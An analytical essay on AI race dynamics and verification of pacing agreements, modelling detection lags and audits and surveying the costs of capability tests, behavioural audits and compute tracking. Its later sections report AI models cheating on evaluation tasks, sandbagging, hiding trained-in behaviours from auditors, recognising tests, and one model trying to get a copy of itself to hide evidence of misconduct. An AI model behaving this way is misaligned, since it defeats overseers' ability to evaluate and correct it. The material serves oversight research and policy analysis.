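The shortage could end. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in one day in October after reporting its results, and investors are asking how the spending will pay off. If companies had to cut back, or if customers wanted less AI than companies expect, chips and data centres might quite suddenly become cheap. Developers in a contest would probably buy more of them. Customers seem to respond similarly to lower prices. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, is slightly above one. This means that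 when the price falls by 10%, customers use a little over 10% more, so their total spending doesn't fall. Their response over several years could be larger.

Compute is therefore becoming abundant in only one of the two senses. A given capability is getting cheaper, which makes a fixed set of safety tests more affordable and lets more developers get close to the frontier. But no leading developer is close to having all the compute it wants, and the two-lab example suggests that the contest would continue even if budgets were many times larger. The cost of working at the frontier may keep the number of leaders small enough for them to negotiate with one another, while the number of developers a few months behind them will probably grow. Release norms will need to cover those developers too to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands for long.

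## How faster detection changes the incentive to defect

A developer tempted to break a pacing agreement needs to know how long it could hide the breach and how far ahead it could get in that time. The detection lag is the time between a breach and others learning of it. The response window is the time they then have to act before the breach gives the developer a decisive lead. Cheaper verification can shorten the detection lag, but more compute can also shorten the response window, because a secret project with more chips moves faster.

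### Restraint when developers meet month after month

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by going Fast whatever its rival does. But developers compete for years, so each can respond to a breach by going Fast from then on. Let T be the monthly payoff for going Fast against a Careful rival, C the payoff when both are Careful, and P the payoff when both go Fast. A payoff of 1 next month is worth d today, where d is the discount factor (for example, 0.9).

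If a breach stays hidden for k months, the cheater gets T in each of those months and P in every month afterwards. In today's terms, that is worth

(T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k) / (1 − d),

while staying Careful is worth C / (1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

d^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − P).

The numerator is the monthly gain from undetected cheating, and the denominator is how far the cheater's monthly payoff falls once its rival retaliates.

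Suppose a developer's monthly payoff is 4 while it cheats undetected, 3 while all developers show restraint, and 2 after its cheating is detected. Restraint is sustained if the monthly discount factor d, raised to the number of months detection takes, is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or one half. If d is 0.9, d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, so a lag of six months sustains restraint and a lag of seven does not. The total discounted payoff from restraint is 30, compared with 29.4 from cheating with the six-month lag and 30.4 with the seven-month lag.

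| Change to the example | Longest lag that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Cheating pays 6 instead of 4 | 2 months |
| Mutual racing pays 1 instead of 2 | 10 months |
| d is 0.95 | 13 months |
| d is 0.8 | 3 months |

A discount factor d of 0.9 a month would suggest a very impatient company, since a payoff a year away would lose 72% of its value. But d also reflects the chance that the competition ends. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone wins for good, d is 0.9 even for a perfectly patient developer. A norm can therefore weaken as developers come to believe the competition is about to end, even if inspectors detect violations as quickly as before.

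False alarms also shorten the longest tolerable detection lag. If there is a 10% chance each month that a mistaken report starts a permanent race, the limit in the original example falls from six months to three. The Careful developer has less to lose by defecting, because it may lose the benefits of cooperation anyway.

Unpredictable detection deters better than a fixed lag of the same average length. If inspectors have a one-in-nine chance of finding a breach each month, they take nine months on average, yet restraint still barely holds when d is 0.9. This is because the cheater might lose its advantage in the first month, and early losses count for more than late ones.

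### How often auditors must look and how much they must find

An outside penalty can take the place of a rival's retaliation. Audits deter a breach if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the breach × penalty ≥ gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer gains 10 by defecting, the penalty is 20, and an audit finds a breach 80% of the time. The expected penalty from an audit is then 16, so the chance of an audit must be at least 10/16, or 0.625, to deter the developer. If audits find only 40% of breaches, the expected penalty is 8, and even a certain audit does not deter. Repeating the audit helps only if a second audit might find what the first missed. If the developer trained its model in a data centre that the auditors don't know about, ten visits to the declared sites will find no more than one visit would.

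Cheaper audits reduce spending on audits but not the penalty needed to deter defection. If an audit costs 2, auditing with a probability of 0.625 costs 1.25 on average. If the price falls to 0.2, the average cost falls to 0.125, but the developer still compares a gain of 10 with a penalty of 20. At a find rate of 0.4, the penalty must be at least 25 no matter how little audits cost. Lower prices strengthen deterrence only if auditors use the savings to audit more often or more thoroughly.

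The condition assumes that a developer keeps what it gained from the breach. If it had to delete the model it trained, it would lose 30 instead of 20 when caught, and a 0.83 chance of an audit would deter it even if the audit had a 0.4 chance of finding the breach. Deletion would remove less of the gain if the developer had already used the model to improve other models.

### Racing and pacing when firms see each other's progress

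The payoffs so far have been fixed, but Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* derives them from profits and danger. Each firm can change its speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, and safety knowledge advances at a speed g, which is less than 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

Pacing means advancing at speed g, in step with safety, which keeps the risk of disaster at zero. A racing firm advances 1 − g faster. The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate at which racing would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk, which may rise.

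| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing together is worth more than pacing together, so the firms have no reason to cooperate. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 1. If the hazard is above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even against a racing rival.

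Between the limits, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither wants to pace alone. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If its rival is certain to keep racing, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up. Pacing lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race.

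Firms could threaten to race forever after any breach. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately, this threat sustains pacing only if both prefer pacing together to racing together, so it doesn't help when the hazard is below the lower limit. Similarly, in the repeated game, if the detection lag is zero, restraint is possible whenever C is greater than P, because a cheater has no time to profit.

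Faster safety research narrows the range of risks at which racing is an equilibrium, but doesn't eliminate it if risk grows in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety. With α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.5 if each unit of that gap adds no more than about 7.5 to the disaster rate. As g approaches 1, this limit falls only to 4, because the extra growth from racing and the extra danger shrink together. If the risk instead jumped to a fixed level as soon as capability passed safety, racing would disappear, because the gain from speed would vanish while the danger stayed the same.

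### What a hidden head start changes

Developers often use models internally before releasing them, so rivals may see only an old version of a company's progress. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, before an internal model becomes public. Profits and danger also begin only then. A firm that stops pacing can race for the whole of L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If g is one half, a lag of eight months gives the defector a lead equal to four months of progress at top speed.

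Once the rival detects the defection, it can race too, but it cannot catch a firm already moving at top speed, so the defector keeps its lead until a disaster happens. At intermediate risk, pacing therefore holds only if the detection lag is no longer than a maximum, L*, at which secretly racing and pacing have equal value.

The paper gives no maximum in months, but its formula can be applied to an example in which α is 0.8 a year, β is 0.5, the discount rate is 0.4, g is 0.5, and the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

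| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.20 | 10 months |
| 0.25 | 21 months |
| 0.30 | 36 months |
| 0.40 or more | Any lag |

With these invented inputs, quick detection matters most when firms see a moderate amount of danger. Firms that see little danger will race even if they can watch each other continuously, while those that see a great deal can hold to a slower pace without monitoring. Developers who disagree about the danger would therefore also disagree about how quickly an inspector needs to detect defection.

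Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the detection lag by reporting on internal progress before release. Whether they would depends on how soon they are allowed to tell a company's rivals what they find, and on how much the company redacts. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report.

The lag model leaves out the danger from unreleased models. A firm that feared accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any release, would have more reason not to race in secret. Hidden progress may therefore affect pacing less than the model implies, at least for a developer that expects to suffer from its own accidents.

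### Why faster news can make rivals wait

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and studies how fast such firms need to learn that a rival has stopped.

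Suppose each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops for good. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing, so they are safe once both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology in any equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too.

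Slow detection weakens that assurance. While a firm that has stopped waits for its rival to notice, its own technology stands still, the rival's improves and the danger continues. If detection is too slow, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there may be others in which both stop.

In the paper's main numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that a firm has stopped takes, on average, more than 15 times as long to arrive as a disaster does while firms race. The threshold is this high because lasting safety is worth so much in the example that even a small chance of it justifies stopping first. The threshold would be lower if firms gained more from each advance or were less patient, and higher if the technology were more dangerous.

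Once detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. They may therefore overshoot the level at which they would have stopped if detection were instant. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection lag, because a firm that keeps going gains only the advantage it can build before its rival reacts.

Faster detection has mixed effects when each firm fears that its rival might never stop racing, whatever it sees. The firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by ignoring the agreed date and racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

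The table uses the same example and assumes that each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being willing to stop.

| Average time for news to arrive | What two willing firms do |
|---|---|
| 3 units | Stop together or race forever, depending on the equilibrium |
| 1 unit | Always race forever |
| 0.5 units | Race forever with a probability of at most 90% |
| No delay | Race forever with a probability of at most 30% |

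Cutting the detection delay from three units to one removes the outcome in which both firms stop. Cutting it further makes that outcome possible again, though the guarantee is weak until detection is almost immediate. If the firms trusted each other more, both could stop at any of these delays. A modest improvement in verification could therefore do harm where developers deeply distrust one another, though in this example this happens only within a narrow range of trust.

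This result depends partly on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A firm that could resume would risk less by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat to resume could support earlier stopping, but could also keep races going past the level at which firms would otherwise stop. The danger may also persist after firms stop. A high but steady risk would then give them no reason to stop, because they would face it either way.

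### An agreement whose clock runs down

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* adds growing compute to the problem of detection. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to pause capability research but continue safety research. They keep adding chips during the pause, and total compute doubles every six months, so either country could secretly restart capability research with more compute than it had when the pause began.

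At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. That is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after 12 months of pause and to 5.74 months after 24, although neither country has gained any capability in the meantime. Gan measures the response window from the start of the secret advance, so the detection lag uses up part of it.

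Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A cheater that inspectors catch within the window gets 1.0, because the other country restarts. To remove the incentive to cheat, the chance of catching a cheater within the window must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. This is the same fraction, (T − C)/(T − P), as in the repeated game.

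Findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, which depends on how much the countries spend on monitoring. The chance of detection within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so halving the window doubles the rate needed for the same chance of detection. Each country spends 27 × m on monitoring and, before that expense, gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month.

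| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9, after which the window is shorter than the required 6.89 months. If the countries need time to restart after a finding, that date comes sooner. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying them would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing.

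| Cost of monitoring | Last month if restarting is immediate | Last month if restarting takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Original | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never supportable | Never supportable |

After month 31.8, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. For comparison, Plan A's pause would last five years.

Deterring a breach is also a lower standard than preventing one. At the minimum monitoring rate, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. To keep that figure to 10%, the countries would need a rate of 0.19 at the start of the pause, more than three times what either would pay for. An agreement that satisfies Gan's condition could therefore fail badly if a government misjudged its own interests or took the risk anyway.

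### When checks and compute both become cheap

Gan's agreement lasts longer when monitoring is cheaper but ends sooner when compute grows faster. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation could be sustained until month 10.9 rather than 18.9.

Gan's formula for two equally capable countries can account for both changes at once. Suppose a secret project becomes decisive once it gains as much capability as 12 months of full-speed work would produce from the start of the pause, with compute doubling every six months.

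| Cost of monitoring | Compute doubles every six months | Compute doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Until month 12.4 | Until month 4.3 |
| Half | Until month 26.2 | Until month 12.2 |

Halving the cost of checks almost exactly offsets the faster growth of compute in this case. The close match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but agreements may not become easier to keep even if checking and compute both become cheap, because the outcome depends on which changes faster.

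The countries could limit new chips as well as research, so that the response window shrinks more slowly. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the window would stop shrinking. Keeping this promise would cost far more than limiting research alone, since the same chips serve paying customers.

Developers could also agree to match each other's safety research. This makes cooperation safer without making cheating more attractive, and Gan estimates that it could extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Inspectors would then have to verify the safety work as well, but the agreement would still last longer unless the extra verification raised monitoring costs by more than 27%.

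In Gan's model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is affordable and both countries have accepted it. The same is true of the repeated game. If A expects B to be Fast every month, A does better by being Fast too, and perfect inspection would not change that. Developers would still need a reason to expect restraint from one another, such as a common starting date or a record of keeping smaller promises. Expectations matter less if the danger is above Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit, where a firm would slow down even if its rival raced.

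### From countries to companies

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers are about firms, so their results apply to developers most directly. Gan's basic mechanism should also apply, because two companies that paused training while adding chips would have less and less time to respond to a secret restart.

The dates are less likely to apply to companies, partly because the leading ones may be closer to one another than Gan's two countries. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too much at the original cost. At half the cost, an agreement could at least begin. If a six-month lead were decisive, an agreement between equals could never begin at the original cost. Cheap verification therefore matters more for close competitors, even though their agreements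 would be harder to keep.

Companies also count the harm from exposing secrets, which Gan leaves out, though he includes the resources that monitoring uses. If inspectors became cheaper but trade secrets stayed just as valuable, the total cost might fall by much less than half. But a government can fine a company or suspend its training, which nobody can do to the United States or China. A credible fine would reduce the gain from cheating and make a shorter window tolerable.

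The number of participants also matters, but Gan and Fudenberg and Koh all model two players. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that repetition may do little to support cooperation in large groups when members see only noisy signals that barely reflect any one member's conduct. Three developers with an inspector in each would not have this problem, but dozens of developers judged by the industry's total chip use might, because one cheater would hardly change the total.

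Even for countries, Gan's dates depend on several assumptions, including national payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose without evidence. If the leader expected 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last supportable date would fall from month 18.9 to 10.8. If the leader's own response window, which Gan fixes at 12 months, also shrank as compute grew, the date could fall to month 12.4.

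The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting. The agreement needs so much monitoring only if a country could use its temporary lead to do something important, such as attack its rival's systems.

Whether detection deters cheating also depends on the estimated danger of a race. The payoffs in the main example are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With the 80% chance from Gan's own simulation of the race, a country that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than restart and join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter the cheater. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat credible, but cooperation can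 then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Two companies relying on the threat of a renewed race would have the same problem if both believed the race would probably destroy them.

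## What can be verified today, and at what cost

An audit deters cheating only if it is likely to find a breach, and that likelihood depends on what the auditors are looking for. They can count the chips in a declared data centre quite easily, but nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Developers checking on one another would want to know what a rival's model can do, whether it behaves well, how much compute the rival has, what the rival uses that compute for, and whether the rival is hiding other models.

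### What a model can do

Testers usually measure capability by running a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The cost varies widely. The cheapest benchmark on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents, cost $13 per evaluation on average. The leaderboard's researchers left one model out of another benchmark because they expected the test to cost about $20,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the whole project cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run.

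One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, costs several hundred dollars. That is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute, but not for a university department that wants to test dozens of models. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes to reduce the cost by stopping a run once software can predict its outcome.

The price of a given result can fall quickly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that three models with the same score on its index cost about $4,800, $1,200 and $900 to test. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost.

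Testers mostly want to know about the newest models, which need harder and longer tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) shows that benchmarking costs have risen overall even though running a model has become cheaper. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5, which scored 85, and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 74. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Cheaper chips would not give them more time.

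A score also depends on how much the testers spend, because a model that gets more time to work often solves more tasks. METR (2026) points out that the score may never level off as spending increases, in which case there is no single "full" score. Two companies could honestly publish different results for the same model and test, so a shared evaluation has to specify the budget as well as the tasks.

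METR ran into a bigger problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the model's cheating (METR, 2026). A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

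| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 67% if they discard the tasks it cheated on and 80% if they count cheating as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon in the first case and within it in the other two.

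METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

Faulty questions add more error. In 2024, software developers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench for OpenAI. OpenAI then discarded 68% of them, often because the instructions were too vague or the scoring could reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that passed this review, though some of those may be faulty too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in a widely used knowledge test contained errors. Finding such faults takes skilled people, so cheaper compute doesn't reduce the cost much.

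A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a sandbagging model on one correct example of the task restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an auditor who saw an improvement couldn't be sure that the model had been hiding anything.

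Tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt, a larger budget or a little more training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, accepts that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. This is a serious problem for any rule that forbids models above a given capability level.

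### Whether a model behaves well

Behaviour is harder to test than capability because the most important behaviour may be rare, or may appear only in situations that seem unmonitored. Automated tools have made the search cheaper. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to simulate scenarios for the model under test and another to score the transcripts for deception and other misconduct. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that other developers would regard the results as neutral.

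In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often automated audits succeed. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess when asked. For example, some models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI investigator questioned each model and listed ten behaviours it suspected. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

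| Test | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, all models | 35.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Best tool, the models it suited best | 86.6% |
| Average across tools, the hardest models | 22.2% |

The best tool used another AI model to write many varied text openings for the model under test to continue. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

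Repeating a cheap audit may not make up for a low success rate, because an investigator that misses something once will often miss it again. If each run had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one of 16 runs would find the behaviour 98% of the time. But on one model with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, compared with 15 of 16 with a suitable one. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't tell in advance which tool is suitable. Sixteen runs also produce 160 guesses, and somebody has to work out which are true.

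Real misconduct could be easier or harder to find than the misconduct in *AuditBench*. *AuditBench* used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, and a more capable model might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may have left clearer traces than misconduct that emerges gradually would leave.

Models can also often detect from artificial details that a scenario is a test, and testers then can't see how the models normally behave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic, and an add-on to the third version uses the instructions and software that a deployed model runs with. Outsiders may need the developer's help to get those, so making tests more realistic could also make them less independent.

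Another cheap check is to have a second model read the reasoning a model writes before answering. This works only if the model doesn't learn to keep its intentions out of that reasoning. OpenAI avoided training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, which METR thinks reduced the pressure to conceal things. Even so, OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

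METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught so much misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed anything worse. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they don't get in an ordinary test before release.

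*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that regulators increasingly ask for assurances that behavioural tests can't provide. It argues that examining a model's inner workings is also necessary, but concedes that the methods are not yet good enough. *AuditBench* supports both points, since tools that examined the models' inner workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools. Anthropic itself describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

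### How much compute a developer has

Compute is easier to check than behaviour because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies supply the special memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

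Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Further work could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, though. Epoch AI has identified the sites of just 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large data centres.

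Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that would be unusual on most buildings of its size. A site with the computing power of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with that of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one open study, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones.

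Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if its owner actively hid it, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. They rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

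How much a hidden site matters depends on what the rules forbid. Proposed international agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 computing operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of these limits, assuming an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40% of that.

| H100s at the hidden site | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
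|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Inspectors need to worry only about enormous hidden sites if the limit is 10^27, but a site too small for satellites to recognise could exceed a limit of 10^24 within a month. Governments would have to lower the limit as better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. More powerful chips would also let the same compute fit into a smaller building.

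Inspectors can also check a chip's approximate location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The check doesn't show what the chip is being used for. If a chip doesn't reply, inspectors know that something may be wrong but not where the chip is.

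### What the chips are doing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains compute accounting, a method inspectors can use if they know where the chips are. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors check it. The owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s and inspectors can verify 98% of their use. Over 30 days, the unverified 2% comes to 288,000 chip-hours. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours on the assumptions above, so it would not fit within one month's unverified use but would fit within three months'. A cheat could save its work and continue later, so inspectors would have to limit the total unverified use over time.

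Training a model is fairly easy to distinguish from running one for users. Gan notes that cloud companies can see which of the two a customer is doing. Inspectors could judge this from outside measurements of the chips, such as power use, without seeing any code.

More detailed checks would involve private data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing them. The inspector stores the hashes and later picks some at random. The company must then send the matching data to a secure facility, which can rerun the computations to check whether the company described them correctly.

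Checking a random sample keeps the cost down. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, no matter how many records there are. Rerunning 1% of the work would add about 1% to the computing bill. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months, and that the parts would cost less than the labour.

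Nobody has tested the complete system, and it has a known security gap. A model's answers can vary slightly when the same computation runs twice, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could hide data in those differences. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and recent software suggests that developers can do so with little overhead. The device makes it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the data centre, but it can't stop the computation itself.

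*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes secure chips that could produce a certificate for each job they run, but notes that earlier attempts by hardware makers had weaknesses that attackers could exploit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are still in research and development. They include meters built into chips and proofs that a developer trained a model as it claimed.

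A company could use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing anything else, but producing the proof takes far more computing than the original computation. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which a modern chip can run in less than a second. Newer methods may be much faster, but proving every step of a frontier training run would multiply its already enormous cost.

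### Telling safety research from capability research

A pacing agreement might restrict capability research while encouraging safety research. Both use the same chips and often similar code. Gan considers them harder to tell apart than training and inference (running a trained model), and points out that genuine safety research can also advance capabilities. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful.

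Developers may also sincerely disagree about what counts as safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing, but one argument they present for it is that alignment researchers need more capable models to study and to help with their work. A developer that believed this could describe training a stronger model as a contribution to safety.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to research on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the company did not keep the pledge. Inspecting a register of chip use could have shown how much compute the responsible team received, but not whether related work elsewhere in the company should have counted toward the pledge.

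Some important research also needs very little compute. An analysis cited by Scher found that about half of the technical innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small, and cheaper compute would let more people own one.

Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret research project would eventually want more chips. If it used a large data centre that inspectors already monitored, the inspectors could review the training code there and ask about any unfamiliar method. This would catch forbidden research when somebody tried to use it, even if inspectors had missed the earlier work.

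### Models that a developer keeps to itself

Outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally. They could look for an unexplained jump in the capabilities of the models they can test. But Scher warns that researchers can't reliably predict how much capability a given amount of compute and data should produce. A jump could therefore justify an inspection but would not prove a breach.

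Compute accounting works better for large models because training one would leave a big gap in the register. It works less well when a developer improves an existing model with further training, which can take much less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore sets a limit of 10^23 operations for further training, a tenth of its limit for training a new model.

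Verification therefore depends heavily on people with inside knowledge, such as embedded evaluators and employees. A government could reward employees for reporting a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also ask employees from different divisions to sign statements that no forbidden project exists. This would cost little, but Scher thinks a highly competent cheat could get around it.

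Inspectors can practically interview researchers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can plausibly advance frontier AI. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project may need few human experts, leaving inspectors with fewer potential witnesses.

### Why inspection exposes secrets

A state may reject even free inspections if they would reveal valuable secrets. States could save money by agreeing to limit weapons, but in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that they rarely do because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn things that help its rivals attack it. An inspector who counts missiles, for example, may learn where they are. If any inspection good enough to catch cheating also makes the inspected state too vulnerable, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in the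 arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War.

Companies may also refuse inspections because of the secrets they would expose. Suppose a pacing agreement is worth $10 billion to a developer, but adequate inspections would expose methods worth $12 billion. The developer would refuse even if the inspectors' fee fell from $50 million to nothing, but it would accept a check that exposed only $1 billion of secrets.

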